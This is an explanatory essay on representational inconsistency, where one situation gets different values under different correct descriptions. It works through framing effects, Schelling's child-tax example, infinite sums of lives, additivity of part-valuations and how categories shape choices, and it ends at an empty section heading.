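# Representational inconsistency: when one situation has several internal descriptions and receives several values

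## What does it mean to value one situation in two ways?

Representational inconsistency occurs when a reasoner gives one situation two different values because it can describe the situation correctly in two ways. This can happen even if the reasoner knows every relevant fact and makes no mistake in arriving at either value, because a reasoner values a situation as it appears in some internal description, and a complicated situation has more than one correct description.

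"Representational inconsistency" is not an established term. Economists, psychologists and philosophers have written about the same failure since at least the early 1980s, usually by naming the rule it breaks. In *Risk Perception in Psychology and Economics*, the economist Arrow (1981) borrowed the word "extensionality" from logic for the rule that people's choices should depend on the options open to them, however those options are described. His example is a shopper's budget, which economists define by income and prices. If her income and every price double, she can afford the same baskets as before. (With £100 and a price of £5 she can buy 20 units, and with £200 and a price of £10 she can still buy 20.) Economists take it as an axiom that she buys the same basket.

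The psychologists Tversky and Kahneman, in *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions*, call the rule the principle of invariance. The philosopher Fisher (2023), in *Description invariance*, gives the version closest to this report's subject. For a perfectly rational agent who knows everything, she writes, "Any given object is evaluated in the same way under alternative descriptions." An object here can be a person, a thing, or a whole state of affairs.

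When people break the rule in an experiment, psychologists call it a framing effect. *Framing*, which traces the history of the term, quotes an early definition by Tversky and Kahneman in which the frame is the decision maker's own conception of the acts, outcomes and contingencies, and is therefore internal. It is clearer to use "frame" for the wording, grouping or reference point that prompts a person to think of a situation in some way, and "description" for the internal representation that results, because a person can hear one wording and think in another.

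### Preference, utility and the reasoner's own concepts

A preference is a comparison between alternatives. The textbook chapter *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory* gives the two axioms economists most often impose on a person's preferences. Completeness requires that the person either prefers one of any two alternatives or is indifferent between them. Transitivity requires that a person who ranks x at least as high as y, and y at least as high as z, also ranks x at least as high as z.

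The same chapter explains how to represent preferences with numbers. Jill writes the alternatives on lined paper, with better ones on higher lines and equally good ones on the same line. Because her preferences are complete, every alternative goes on some line, and because they are transitive, no alternative appears on two lines. Any numbering that gives higher lines higher numbers is a utility function. The numbers show only the order of the alternatives, not amounts of pleasure or usefulness, so 3, 2, 1 would work as well as 10, 6, 4.

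In the simplest theory, Jill writes a complete state of the world on each line. *Values*, a wiki page on agent foundations (the theory of what agents are and how they pursue goals), describes the canonical picture as a function that takes in a full specification of the world and returns a real number for how good that world is. But the page treats this picture as an idealization, because no agent holds a full specification of the world. An agent has a world model, a set of concepts and laws it uses to describe things, which is much smaller than the world and probably loses information. The agent's values therefore have to be stated in the model's terms.

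Demski (2020) makes a related point in *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*. If an agent cared about beauty and its utility function ranged over physical configurations of the universe, down to the quarks, the function would have to contain a beauty detector that worked on a list of particle positions. Demski prefers to start from events that the agent can think about, which treats tables and chairs as no less basic than quarks. A reviewer who found much of Demski's case weak accepted that the difficulty is real, since an agent whose values ranged over physical states would have to change what those values range over each time its understanding of physics improved.

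The point also holds for ordinary choices. *Separability*, a chapter from a course on decision theory, describes someone looking for a flat who cares only about size, location and price. Strictly speaking, she assigns numbers to living in a flat with certain attributes, not to the flats themselves. The chapter writes these attributes as a list, such as 40 square metres, central, £500 a month. If the size is worth 1 to her, the location 2 and the rent −1, the list is worth 2. Every flat that fits the list is also worth 2, but only because the list describes it.

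### The definition

Some notation makes the problem exact. Let w stand for a situation, meaning a state of affairs in the world however anyone describes it, and let r stand for a description in the reasoner's head. A relation D links the two: D(w, r) holds when r correctly describes w. The valuation v assigns a number v(r) to each description. The reasoner's values are consistent when

v(r1) = v(r2) for every situation w and all r1, r2 such that D(w, r1) and D(w, r2).

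If the condition holds, v yields a utility function u on situations, defined by u(w) = v(r), where r is any correct description of w. If the condition fails for even one situation, no such u exists, because u(w) would have to equal two different numbers. A reasoner can therefore assign a number to every description and still not have a utility function over the world.

A description r counts as a correct description of a situation w, written D(w, r), only when r singles out w, given what the reasoner knows. Being true of w is not enough. The description "something gets built in the town" is true of many plans. If it were a correct description of each, they would all have to share its one value to be consistent, and nobody could consistently prefer one building plan to another. A coarse description merges details and may fit several situations, so its value has to be some kind of average over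 them.

### A town plan with two values

A town council must choose between two plans for a district. Plan W replaces some old streets with flats, and Plan X repairs the existing houses. One councillor can think of W as homes for 500 families (r1) or as the end of an old neighbourhood (r2). Both descriptions are correct. She values W at 10 under r1 and at 4 under r2, and she values X at 6 however she describes it.

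| Description | Plan described | Valuation |
|---|---|---|
| r1: homes for 500 families | W | 10 |
| any correct description of X | X | 6 |
| r2: the end of an old neighbourhood | W | 4 |

The table is a complete and transitive ranking of descriptions, so it violates neither axiom. The problem appears only when the councillor ranks plans instead of descriptions, because W is on both the top and bottom lines of Jill's paper. She prefers W to X when she thinks of the families, but prefers X when she thinks of the old streets. Changing the numbers doesn't help, since any renumbering that preserves the order leaves X between the two entries for W.

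Bermúdez (2022), in *Against extensionality*, calls this pattern a quasi-cyclical preference. An agent prefers an outcome under one frame to some alternative A, prefers A to the same outcome under a second frame, and knows all along that both frames describe the same outcome. His leading example is Agamemnon in Aeschylus's play, whose fleet will get no wind unless he sacrifices his daughter Iphigenia. Agamemnon prefers following the will of the goddess Artemis to failing his ships and people, but prefers failing them to murdering his daughter. He knows that obeying the goddess and murdering his daughter are the same act. Bermúdez thinks such preferences can be rational, which most decision theorists deny, but the pattern is the same either way.

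Weisel and Zultan (2022), in *Frames, trade-offs, and perspectives*, object that Bermúdez's argument conflates preferences over outcomes with preferences over aspects of outcomes. The councillor is not inconsistent if she merely likes the housing in W and dislikes the demolition, since nearly every plan has something to like and something to dislike. So r1 and r2, despite their short labels, must each stand for a full account of W. The demolition appears in r1 as a downside of housing the families, and the flats appear in r2 as what replaces the streets. Both accounts contain the same facts, arranged differently, and the 10 and the 4 are each her valuation of the whole plan.

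One could also remove the inconsistency by declaring that W-as-housing and W-as-demolition are two different situations, each with its own value. *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory* describes the same move for transitivity. If "x when the alternative is y" and "x when the alternative is z" count as different things, circular preferences are no longer circular, but transitivity no longer excludes anything. To block this move, the chapter cites the philosopher John Broome's principle that outcomes count as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one of them. W-as-housing and W-as-demolition don't differ at all, since the same people get flats and the same streets come down under both descriptions.

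### Five conditions that look the same from outside

An observer who sees the councillor vote for W on one occasion and X on another cannot yet conclude that her values are inconsistent, because other conditions produce the same votes.

The councillor may give the plan two values simply because she doesn't know something. Fisher imagines a history student who admires Cicero's speeches against Catiline, thinks little of Tully's legal defences, and has never learned that Cicero and Tully are the same man. Fisher attributes the student's two ratings of one man's oratory to a lack of knowledge, not incoherence. A councillor who read r1 and r2 in separate folders, and took them for two plans, would be in the same position. The choice of words can also give her information about the plan. Levy (2022), in *Framing provides reasons*, argues that a frame can work as implicit testimony. If the planning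 officer says "homes for 500 families", the councillor may reasonably infer that the officer thinks well of the plan, which is evidence about the plan. For the example to be a case of representational inconsistency, she must still give the plan both values, 10 and 4, after she has learned everything that the choice of words could have told her.

Ignorance does not excuse every difference, though. Fisher's second character tries on a yellow dress without knowing that Givenchy made it, and then rates how well it fits. If she would rate the fit higher on hearing "the Givenchy one" than on hearing "the yellow one", her ignorance of the maker does not justify the difference, because she has already tried the dress on and neither phrase tells her anything more about the fit.

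Bad arithmetic is easier to rule out. Arrow reports a study in which physicians chose between two cancer treatments. Some saw the chances of surviving each stage and others saw the chances of dying, and the two groups chose differently. Each chance of dying is 1 minus the chance of surviving, which Arrow calls "a trivial calculation", and it is hard to believe that physicians could not do it. Also, when someone makes a calculation error, her own method gives a different answer from the one she reached. A councillor who added up her scores for W and wrote 10 instead of 4 would correct it as soon as someone showed her the sum. In the running example, she has no such error to correct. Some equivalences are much harder to see than a subtraction, and Fisher notes that agents may fail to infer everything their beliefs imply. The clean case therefore assumes logical omniscience, meaning that the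 reasoner knows every logical consequence of what it knows.

Random noise would make the councillor's votes vary even if she always described W in the same way. According to *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory*, some economists regard departures from the axioms as random noise, although experiments have also found systematic departures. Repeated valuations can distinguish the two. Suppose that each valuation is a fixed level plus an error that averages out to zero. If the fixed level is 7 for both descriptions, she might say 10 on Monday and 4 on Tuesday, but the average gap between her valuations under r1 and r2 will shrink towards zero as she repeats them. If the levels are 10 and 4, the average gap will settle at 6. In a 1981 article, Tversky and Kahneman compared the effect of frames to a change of visual perspective, which can reverse the apparent sizes of two objects. The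 comparison fits the second case, because the sizes look the same each time from a given viewpoint but differ between viewpoints.

Tastes also change. A councillor may love new flats at thirty and old streets at sixty, in which case her two values for W belong to different dates. *Separability* describes someone who prefers £100 now to £105 tomorrow but also prefers £105 in eleven days to £100 in ten. If those attitudes stay the same for ten days, she will then want the £100 and disagree with her earlier self, although only the date has changed. Decision theorists call this time inconsistency. A subscript for time distinguishes these cases from representational inconsistency. When tastes change, the value of one description differs between two times. Representational inconsistency occurs at a single time t, when v_t(r1) ≠ v_t(r2). Here v_t(r) is the value the reasoner would assign at t if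 r were the description in mind, so the definition applies even if nobody can think in both descriptions at the same instant.

The last condition is the hardest to distinguish from representational inconsistency. The councillor may have no settled preference between W and X. She has never worked out how to weigh housing against lost streets, so whichever description she is given tips her answer. Her preferences are then incomplete, because she has no value for W that would rank it against X, whereas in the running example she has two values for W. Her votes would look the same in either case. One possible test is to show her both descriptions together and ask for a ranking. Someone with incomplete preferences should say that she cannot give one, and someone with two values should report a firm ranking under each description. But people's reports about themselves may not be accurate enough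 to reveal the difference. The difference also matters to the theory, because Sher and McKenzie (2022), in *Incomplete preferences and rational framing effects*, argue that description invariance presupposes complete preferences. They doubt that reason requires completeness, and hold that without this requirement framing effects can be rational.

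## Why do full information and unlimited computation not settle the value?

The councillor values plan W at 10 when she thinks of homes for 500 families and at 4 when she thinks of the end of an old neighbourhood. Neither finding out more about the plan nor thinking harder would be enough to settle the plan's value.

With full information, she knows exactly what W is, including the rents, the floor plans, the names of the families who will move out and the date on which each wall comes down. But r1 and r2 are both correct descriptions of W, so everything she learns fits both of them.

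She can compute what each description implies. From r1 she can derive that the old streets disappear, and from r2 that 500 families get homes, until she has proved that both describe the same plan. (For some kinds of description, no algorithm can check every such equivalence, but suppose she has the answers anyway.) She now knows that she has given one plan two values, 10 and 4. If she accepts description invariance, she cannot keep both, but neither the facts nor logic determines how to change them. She could raise the 4 to 10, lower the 10 to 4, or move both to 7, and she would be consistent in each case. Her choice affects her vote, because she values plan X at 6. She will vote for W if she settles on 10 or 7, and for X if she settles on 4.

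Computation can settle some cases in which two descriptions of the same situation receive different values. Kahneman (2002), in *Maps of Bounded Rationality*, points out that few people can see that 137 × 24 and 3,288 are the same number without working it out, and concludes that no finite mind can achieve invariance. Suppose a shopkeeper guesses £3,000 for 137 crates of 24 bottles and £3,300 for 3,288 loose bottles. If her rule is £1 a bottle, she can correct both guesses to £3,288 with one multiplication. This works because she already had a rule that gives the same price however she counts the bottles. The councillor has no such rule for plans, so with unlimited computation he or she would see at once that the descriptions are equivalent and still have two values for W.

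"Full information" here means knowing everything about the plan and its consequences, including what people will think of it, but not a further fact about its true value. The argument depends on this restriction. If there is an objective fact about how good W is, and the councillor knows it, she can discard whichever valuation is wrong. A philosopher who believes in objective values can accept the argument with this restriction, but would add that W has one right value, which cannot be worked out from rents and floor plans alone.

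### Schelling's tax schedule

The economist Thomas Schelling found a conflict of this kind in tax policy and tested it on his students at Harvard's Kennedy School. The Bleeding Heart Libertarians blog post *Helping the Poor Is Not Intuitive* retells the story from Kahneman's *Thinking, Fast and Slow*. Schelling told the students that the tax code allows a standard exemption for each child, and asked whether the exemption should be larger for the rich than for the poor. Almost all said no. He then pointed out that the code could have treated a family with two children as the normal case and imposed a surcharge on families with fewer. He asked whether the childless poor should pay as large a surcharge as the childless rich, and the students again said no.

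Some invented figures show why the two answers conflict. For simplicity, every couple has one child or none, and half of the rich couples have a child.

| Couple | Tax under schedule P | Tax under schedule Q |
|---|---|---|
| Poor, one child | $2,000 | $2,000 |
| Poor, no child | $3,000 | $3,000 |
| Rich, one child | $28,000 | $28,500 |
| Rich, no child | $30,000 | $29,500 |

P and Q raise the same revenue and treat poor couples identically. They differ only in how much a rich couple saves by having a child, which is $2,000 under P and $1,000 under Q.

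Suppose a student takes the childless couple as her baseline. P pays the rich a bonus of $2,000 for a child and the poor only $1,000, which she thinks is unfair, so she prefers Q. If she instead takes the couple with a child as her baseline, Q imposes the same $1,000 surcharge on childless couples whether they are rich or poor, which she also thinks is unfair, so she prefers P.

No tax schedule can satisfy both of the students' answers. Let d_poor be the tax on a poor couple without a child minus the tax on a poor couple with one, and let d_rich be the same difference for rich couples. At each income level, the bonus for having a child and the surcharge for not having one both equal this difference. The students' answer about bonuses therefore requires d_rich ≤ d_poor, while their answer about surcharges requires d_rich > d_poor.

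The students are not missing any facts about the schedule, since the four payments are the whole of it. The only arithmetic is a subtraction, and Schelling told them what it shows. They could still ask for more background, such as how badly poor families need the money or whether tax breaks lead people to have more children. But the answers would bear on both descriptions equally, because a family has the same money left whether the government speaks of a bonus or a surcharge. (If the word "surcharge" on a tax form insulted childless people, the two forms would be two different policies. The students can avoid this complication by imagining that the form shows only the amount due.)

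The American tax code at the time resembled schedule P. McCaffery and Baron (2003) explain in *Framing and Taxation* that parents could deduct about $3,000 per child from their taxable income. The deduction saved a family in the 15% bracket $450 and a family in the 30% bracket $900, although the benefit shrank over certain income ranges. A student who heard this described as a bonus for parents would object that the rich got more for each child. If the same rule was described as a surcharge on the childless, the rich paid a larger surcharge than the poor.

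Politicians and their critics also choose different baselines. Econlib's *Tax Rates, Surcharges, and Framing* recounts how the American politician J. D. Vance said families with children should pay lower taxes than families without. A critic on Twitter restated this as saying childless adults should pay a higher rate.

### What are the intuitions about?

Kahneman thinks that both of the students' answers come from the simple rule of favouring the poor when in doubt. In the passage that Bleeding Heart Libertarians quotes, he writes that there is no underlying preference that the frame could distort, and that "our moral intuitions are about descriptions, not about substance."

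The tax table shows how this can happen. Favouring the poor means giving them more, or taking less from them, than some baseline would. The table lists four payments but no baseline. The student needs one to apply her rule to P or Q, and she gets it from the words "bonus" and "surcharge". Learning more about the schedule would not help her, because the baseline is not part of it.

McCaffery and Baron instead think that people come to a tax question with several independent norms, such as avoiding penalties, helping children and expecting the rich to pay more. These norms conflict, and people judge by whichever one the presentation makes most salient. On this account, a student may have held all her norms throughout, and the wording only determines which of them she uses. Either account is enough for the argument here, because her overall valuation of the schedule still depends on the description.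 But the inconsistency may be easier to repair on McCaffery and Baron's account, since someone with several stable norms can at least try to weigh them against one another, whereas Kahneman's student has no settled view to discover.

A classroom story is weak evidence that people in general have both intuitions, and later tests have had mixed results. McCaffery and Baron found the pattern in web studies, but they also report that Traub, who gave questionnaires to 219 employees of German firms in 1999, rejected Schelling's hypothesis. Kuehnhanss and Heyndels (2018) surveyed 608 political decision-makers, who granted poor families the higher premium for having children when the question concerned benefits, and rich families the higher premium when it concerned taxes. The difference can be large for a real family. In the extreme version that FREE Policy Briefs sets out, a poor family gets a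 substantial premium for its first child under one description and nothing under the other, and the reverse is true for a rich family. For the argument, though, a single well-informed person with both intuitions would be enough.

It might help the students to think longer about their own values instead of about the schedule, since this sometimes works. In *Can We Trust Our Intuitions?*, an interview with the philosopher Voorhoeve (2009), Kahneman described a Canadian survey in which people thought it deeply immoral for car insurance rates to depend on where a driver lives. Yet they accepted that a proper rate is proportional to the driver's chance of being in an accident, even one she does not cause, and they could see that this chance depends on where she lives. Kahneman thought that one could train them to recognise their first reaction as a mistake. Like the shopkeeper, they accepted a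 principle that they had not yet applied.

Other intuitions are harder to overrule. Kahneman's example is a runaway trolley that will kill five people unless someone pushes a large man off a bridge into its path. He found the push deeply repugnant but could see no sensible rule behind his reaction. Voorhoeve suggested that he should then overrule it. Kahneman replied that his intuitions about abstract theories were weaker than his intuitions about cases. He expected people to build moral systems by suppressing some intuitions and relying on others. He saw "no uniquely reasonable way" to do this, so people who start from different intuitions end up with different moral systems.

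This was Kahneman's expectation, not an experimental result, and he admitted that his own position was incoherent. Pushing a man is also a different act from diverting a trolley with a lever, whereas Schelling's bonus and surcharge describe the same schedule. But the comparison with insurance shows that the students would need to already accept a principle that identifies the right baseline. They will find that principle by reflecting if they have one, but otherwise they will have to choose a baseline rather than discover it, however long they reflect.

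### A world with infinitely many lives

A reasoner could try to avoid baselines by adopting an explicit rule, for instance that the value of a world is the sum of the values of the lives in it. This rule works if the number of lives is finite, because the total is the same in whatever order she adds them. With infinitely many lives, the rule can fail because the total can depend on the order.

Imagine a world that contains infinitely many lives worth +1 each and infinitely many lives worth −1 each. The reasoner knows every one of them. Nobody can add infinitely many numbers in one go, so she adds a batch, notes the running total, adds another batch, and asks what the running totals approach. Here are three ways to do it:

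(+1 −1) + (+1 −1) + (+1 −1) + … = 0

+1 + (−1 +1) + (−1 +1) + … = 1

(+1 +1 −1) + (+1 +1 −1) + … = ∞

The running totals are 0, 0, 0 in the top line, 1, 1, 1 in the middle line and 1, 2, 3 in the bottom line. All three lines count every life exactly once. The bottom line uses up good lives twice as fast as bad ones, but neither supply runs out, and the thousandth bad life still appears in the thousandth batch.

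If she adds the lives in the top line one at a time, the running total switches between 1 and 0 forever and never converges. She could take the average of the running totals instead, but it approaches ½ if she begins with a good life and −½ if she begins with a bad one.

Batches are not essential to the problem. Suppose that the lives are worth 1, −1/2, 1/3, −1/4 and so on. Added one at a time in this order, they approach a total of about 0.69. Now suppose that she adds one good life and then two bad ones each time:

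1 − 1/2 − 1/4 + 1/3 − 1/6 − 1/8 + …

If she combines each good life with the bad life just after it, the series becomes 1/2 − 1/4 + 1/6 − 1/8 + …. Each term is half the corresponding term in the original series, so the same lives now total about 0.35. Mathematicians call such a series conditionally convergent. In *Too Much of a Good Thing*, Meacham uses this series to construct a bet with no well-defined expected value.

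Unlimited computing power does not help a reasoner who can already work out all of these totals. She needs to know which order to use, and she cannot learn that from a complete list of who lives and how well they live.

Meacham argues that infinite worlds are a real possibility. Many contemporary physical theories imply a tiny chance, in each unit of time, that a sentient being will form in any reasonably sized region of space. Many cosmological theories suggest that the universe will last forever. Together, he says, they imply that, with probability 1, there will be infinitely many individuals, so anyone who gives these theories some credence has to make decisions about such worlds.

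The reasoner could decline to give any total, on the grounds that an infinite sum has no meaning until someone states the limiting process that defines it. She would then have no value for the world, so her preferences would be incomplete instead of inconsistent. But she would also lose some comparisons that look obvious. In one of Meacham's cases, infinitely many babies have candy, each baby has a value of 2, and someone can steal from one of them and lower that baby's value to 1. Stealing is plainly worse, but by the usual standards both totals are undefined. Meacham therefore compares the outcomes baby by baby, subtracting each baby's value if the theft happens from its value if it doesn't. The differences are 1, 0, 0 and so on, which add up to 1, so not stealing is better.

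This method works because the same babies exist in both outcomes, so it is clear which life to compare with which. Meacham explicitly assumes that a natural pairing exists, and separately considers what to do without one. Suppose worlds A and B have no people in common, and each contains infinitely many lives worth 1 and infinitely many worth 2. If the reasoner pairs ones with ones and twos with twos, every difference is zero.

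But she could also pair every second 1 in A with a 1 in B, using all of B's 1s. She then pairs the remaining 1s in A with every second 2 in B, and the 2s in A with the remaining 2s in B. Under this pairing, nobody in B is worse off than their partner in A and infinitely many people are better off, so B is infinitely better than A. If she swaps A and B, the same procedure makes A infinitely better than B.

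### Does the order belong to the world?

Someone who wants to keep the sum can object that people live at particular places and times, so a world in which two good lives follow each bad one is a different situation from a world in which good and bad lives alternate. Valuing the first at infinity and the second at 0 would then be consistent.

This is partly right. Kahneman writes that there is no general answer to whether two decision problems are the same. He and Tversky avoided the question by counting something as a framing effect only if the decision makers, on reflection, considered the two problems effectively identical. By that standard, a reasoner who thinks on reflection that the arrangement of lives matters is looking at two situations. She has to accept the odd consequence that moving people to different centuries could turn a world worth nothing into an infinitely good one without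 making anybody's life better, but she can accept it without contradicting herself.

Even so, fixing the order does not determine the total. The sums that gave 0 and 1 take the lives in the same order and differ only in how they group them. Suppose that one person lives in each century, and that the lives alternate between good and bad, starting with a good one. Counting the centuries two at a time gives 0, while counting the first century by itself and the rest two at a time gives 1.

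Space helps even less, because an infinite space has no first place from which to start counting. In one example, an infinite line has one life at every whole number, worth +1 at each positive number and −1 at zero and each negative number. A reasoner picks a starting point and counts outwards, adding one life from each side at every step. If she starts between 0 and 1, each good life on her right cancels a bad life on her left, and the total is always 0. If she starts between 3 and 4, the first three lives on her left are also good. After r steps, with r at least 3, the right side contributes r and the left side contributes 3 − (r − 3), so the total stays at 6. The lives have the same places and values in both counts, and nothing about the line makes one starting point better than another.

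Time may not put lives into a single order if they are scattered across space, even if the universe has a first moment. According to special relativity, observers in relative motion can disagree about which of two distant events happened first.

A reasoner can avoid these problems by caring about one particular starting point and one particular way of forming batches. Her rule will then give consistent totals wherever the sums approach a limit. But she has added something to her values, because neither the facts about the lives nor any calculation determines where to start.

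### Sets of possible worlds

A more radical objection holds that representational inconsistency is impossible. Philosophers and decision theorists often take the things an agent values to be propositions, and treat a proposition as a set of possible worlds (complete ways things could be). Kahneman gives "Team A beat team B" and "Team B lost to team A" as two sentences that convey the same information but bring different thoughts to mind. They are true in exactly the same possible worlds, so they express the same proposition, and a function assigns each proposition only one value. On this view, an agent cannot value the two sentences differently, and the councillor cannot have two values for W.

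It helps to write the objection out. Let s(r) be the set of possible worlds in which the description r is true. The objector assumes that there is a function V, defined on sets of worlds, such that

v(r) = V(s(r)) for every description r.

If r1 and r2 are true in the same worlds, then s(r1) = s(r2), and it follows that v(r1) = v(r2).

The deduction is valid, but the assumption already contains the conclusion. Like a utility function on situations, V exists only if the reasoner gives equal values to any two descriptions that are true in the same worlds, which is the description invariance in question. A shop's database with one price field for each product cannot hold two prices for a tin of soup, even if the soup is labelled with different prices on two shelves. Similarly, a theory that uses V can represent only consistent reasoners, so its failure to represent the councillor is not evidence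 that she does not exist.

An objector might then say that Schelling's students were unsure which worlds the word "surcharge" picked out before he explained the equivalence, and had no settled value for the schedule once they understood it. Uncertainty fits someone like the history student who has never learned that Cicero is Tully, but not people who have just worked through the subtraction with their teacher. Some of them may have had no settled value afterwards, but whether a particular student had two values or none is a question about her psychology, which nobody can answer from the definition of a set.

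Assigning values to sets of possible worlds also doesn't determine the value in the infinite case. The world with infinitely many +1 and −1 lives is one possible world, so V must give the set containing only that world a single value, but that value could be 0, 1 or ∞.

The objection succeeds for some reasoners. If a program that plays noughts and crosses stores one score for each arrangement of the board, two sequences of moves that lead to the same board always get the same score. Arrow's shopper is also consistent if she first lists the baskets she can afford and then chooses from the list, because both of her budgets give the same list.

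More generally, the objection holds for any reasoner that works out which worlds a description allows and only then assigns a value. Such a reasoner can still assign two values if it fails to notice that two descriptions allow the same worlds, and the economist Barton Lipman has modelled agents that fall short of logical omniscience in this way. Logical omniscience removes these errors, so unlimited computation is enough for these reasoners. Demski's argument that values need not start from complete worlds is one reason to doubt that every reasoner is like this. The councillor starts from the families or from the streets, and she still has two values, 10 and 4, after proving that both lead to plan W.

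## Why does the problem grow with complexity?

The councillor has only two descriptions of plan W because the example is small. A real plan for a district affects rents, bus routes, drains, shops and a primary school, and she could arrange these effects in her head in many ways. This complexity gives her values more chances to conflict, though it doesn't guarantee that they will. She has more descriptions to keep consistent, and regrouping the parts can change a total by more. Her summaries have to leave more out, and the concepts she learned from ordinary cases have to cover combinations she has never judged.

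### Counting the descriptions

Suppose that a plan has three effects, on housing (H), old streets (S) and traffic (T). The councillor can think about them one at a time or lump some of them together, which gives five groupings:

- H | S | T
- HS | T
- HT | S
- ST | H
- HST

In the grouping HS | T, she weighs the new homes and the streets they replace together, and the traffic separately. The number of ways to group n elements, with each element in exactly one group, is the nth Bell number. *Bell number diagrams* (Dickau, 1996) draws the groupings of small sets, and *Bell or exponential numbers*, in the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS), lists the counts for larger sets.

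| Elements | Groupings |
|---|---|
| 3 | 5 |
| 4 | 15 |
| 5 | 52 |
| 10 | 115,975 |
| 20 | 51,724,158,235,372 |

The 15 groupings of four effects can be counted by adding noise to the other three and considering which effects share its group. If noise is alone, the other three can form 5 groupings. If it shares a group with one of them (3 choices), the remaining two can form 2 groupings, which makes 6. If it shares a group with two of them (3 choices), one effect is left over, which makes 3. If all four are together, there is 1. The same reasoning gives every Bell number from the smaller ones. Adding a tenth effect multiplies the count by about 5.5, and adding a twentieth multiplies it by nearly 9.

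To be consistent, the councillor has to give every grouping of a plan's effects the same value. Suppose she valued each grouping separately, and each later value had an independent 99% chance of agreeing with her first one. With three effects there are five groupings, so all the values would agree with probability 0.99^4, or about 96%. With five effects there are 52 groupings, and the probability would fall to 0.99^51, or about 60%. With ten effects it would be practically zero.

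The Bell numbers count opportunities for inconsistency, not actual inconsistencies. Similar descriptions tend to receive similar values, and a person thinks in a handful of groupings at most, since most of the 115,975 groupings are as odd as "the drains and the school roof, taken together". A single rule can also make all the values agree, as the shopkeeper's £1 a bottle did. But the Bell numbers leave out some opportunities, because two of Schelling's students could group the tax payments in the same way and still start from different baselines.

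### When regrouping changes the total

A natural way to value something complicated is to break it into parts, value each part and add up the results. Write g(P) for the value of a part P. The value of a description r is then

v(r) = the sum of g(P) over all the parts P in r.

Take one grouping in which A and B are separate parts, and another that is identical except that A and B form a single part. The other parts contribute the same amount to both totals, so they cancel out. The two totals are equal only if

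g(A and B together) = g(A) + g(B).

This must hold for any two parts with no element in common, because some grouping contains both. A function g with this property is called additive. If g is additive, splitting every part into single elements doesn't change the total, so all groupings give the same answer. A valuation that sums over parts is therefore consistent across groupings exactly when g is additive.

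Suppose g assigns a value of √x to a gain of £x, so a gain four times as large is worth only twice as much. Someone who receives £100 can group the money in several ways.

| Grouping of £100 | Value |
|---|---|
| one gain of £100 | 10 |
| two gains of £50 | about 14.1 |
| one gain of £50 and two of £25 | about 17.1 |
| four gains of £25 | 20 |

If she divides the £100 into n equal gains, their value is n × √(100/n), or 10√n. A hundred gains of £1 are worth 100 to her, ten times as much as the single gain, and the gap grows as she divides the money more finely. (People's probability judgments can shift in a similar way when someone lists the parts of an event, which psychologists call unpacking.) A function that curves the other way, such as x², makes the single gain worth more than the separate ones. If a larger gain is never worth less than a smaller one, only functions that multiply the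 amount by a constant avoid the problem.

Additivity is a demanding requirement because the parts of a plan often affect each other's value. A bridge may be worth 0 without a road to it, and the road worth 1 without the bridge, while the two together are worth 8. If the councillor values them separately and adds the results, she gets 1, but if she thinks of them as "a river crossing", she gets 8. Making g additive would be the wrong fix, since the bridge and the road really are worth more together. The number of pairs that could interact like this grows from 3 in a plan with three parts to 45 in a plan with ten.

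The derivation applies only to valuations that add up the values of the parts. Someone who adds up all the money before taking the square root gets 10 for every grouping of the £100. A councillor who judges a plan entirely by how its worst-off resident fares also gets one answer, however she groups the residents. She could value the bridge and the road consistently by valuing the complete list of what the council will build. But she may have broken the plan into parts because valuing it all at once was too hard.

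### Summaries that keep different facts

Nobody can keep all of a large plan in mind, so people think in coarse descriptions, which keep different facts depending on their purpose. Amir, Niv and Langdon (2024), in *States as goal-directed concepts*, observe that hungry people tend to view the objects around them as edible or inedible, while cold people view the same objects by their ability to produce heat. Both ways of sorting are correct, but each leaves out information that the other keeps.

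Ho and colleagues proposed a rule in 2022 for choosing among such simplifications. For a simplified description c, it is

value of c = expected utility of acting on the plan made with c − cost of thinking with c.

A machine that only has to find its way out of a hedge maze can use a floor plan. One that trims the hedges needs their heights, and one that clears the paths needs the weight of each obstacle. Each machine has one job, so the rule picks a suitable description for it. But the councillor cares about homes, streets and traffic at once. If she cannot keep them all in mind, any summary she uses will leave out something she values.

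A third plan, Z, offers many new homes, worth 12 to her, and involves heavy demolition, worth −8, so she values it at 4 when she considers both facts. Suppose that half of all plans offer many homes and half offer few, worth 4. Half involve heavy demolition and half light, worth −2, independently of the number of homes. If she thinks only of Z's many homes, she fills in the average value for demolition, −5, and gets 7. If she thinks only of its heavy demolition, she fills in the average value for homes, 8, and gets 0. Plan X is still worth 6 to her, so she prefers Z to X under the first summary and X to Z under the second.

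Both 7 and 0 are reasonable estimates if she has really forgotten the missing fact, but she is inconsistent if she could still state it when asked.

The number of possible summaries rises quickly with the number of facts. A councillor who can keep three facts in mind can form only one summary of a plan with three facts, and it leaves nothing out. She can form 20 summaries of a plan with six facts and 1,140 of a plan with twenty. A better memory would help her, and a reasoner who could keep every fact in mind would not need summaries. But a better memory would not help with r1 and r2, which both contain all the facts about W.

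### Masha's categories

One philosopher argues that the categories in a coarse description can themselves be part of what a person values. In his example, Masha grew up in a religious Jewish household and later became an atheist. She no longer sees or feels any reason to keep meat and dairy apart. But she still asks herself "meat or dairy?" when she plans lunch, and she still divides one day from the next at sunset. If she asked "spicy or not?" instead, she might choose a different meal. For instance, she may never consider a cheeseburger because it fits neither answer to "meat or dairy?", even though she no longer objects to eating one.

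The argument draws on reinforcement learning, a theory of how an agent learns from rewards which action to take in which state. Someone has to divide the world into states and actions before the theory can be applied. In noughts and crosses, the division is obvious from the board. It is much less obvious for a person planning tomorrow, who could ask whether to work or relax, whether to stay at home or go out, or many other questions. So her own categories can affect the answer more when the problem is more open-ended.

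The philosopher argues that human categories have sources besides values, in answer to the objection that Masha's values are entirely secular and her categories merely out of date. The objection would hold for a maze machine whose designer chose its rewards and then worked out the best categories for earning them, because those categories would only reflect the rewards. In 2018, Gerwien and von Stutterheim asked French and German speakers to watch videos and press a key whenever a new event began. French speakers tend to use a new verb when a moving person turns, while German speakers tend to keep the same one. In the study, the French speakers were more likely to press the key when the direction changed. People may also keep old categories in memory, because reorganising them after every change of values would take effort and risk mistakes.

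This evidence shows that categories have sources other than a person's current goals, but it does not show that categories are values. A German speaker who lets a turn go by without pressing the key does not seem to care less about turns. The philosopher also knows of no experiment on whether past values survive in present categories, and restricts the argument to agents with limited computing power. So the philosopher may go too far in concluding that Masha is ambivalent and could resolve this by changing either her categories or her explicit values. It is easier to accept that Masha can sincerely disown a value and still divide her options by it, so asking her what she values will not reveal everything that affects her choice.

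### When the features of a concept come apart

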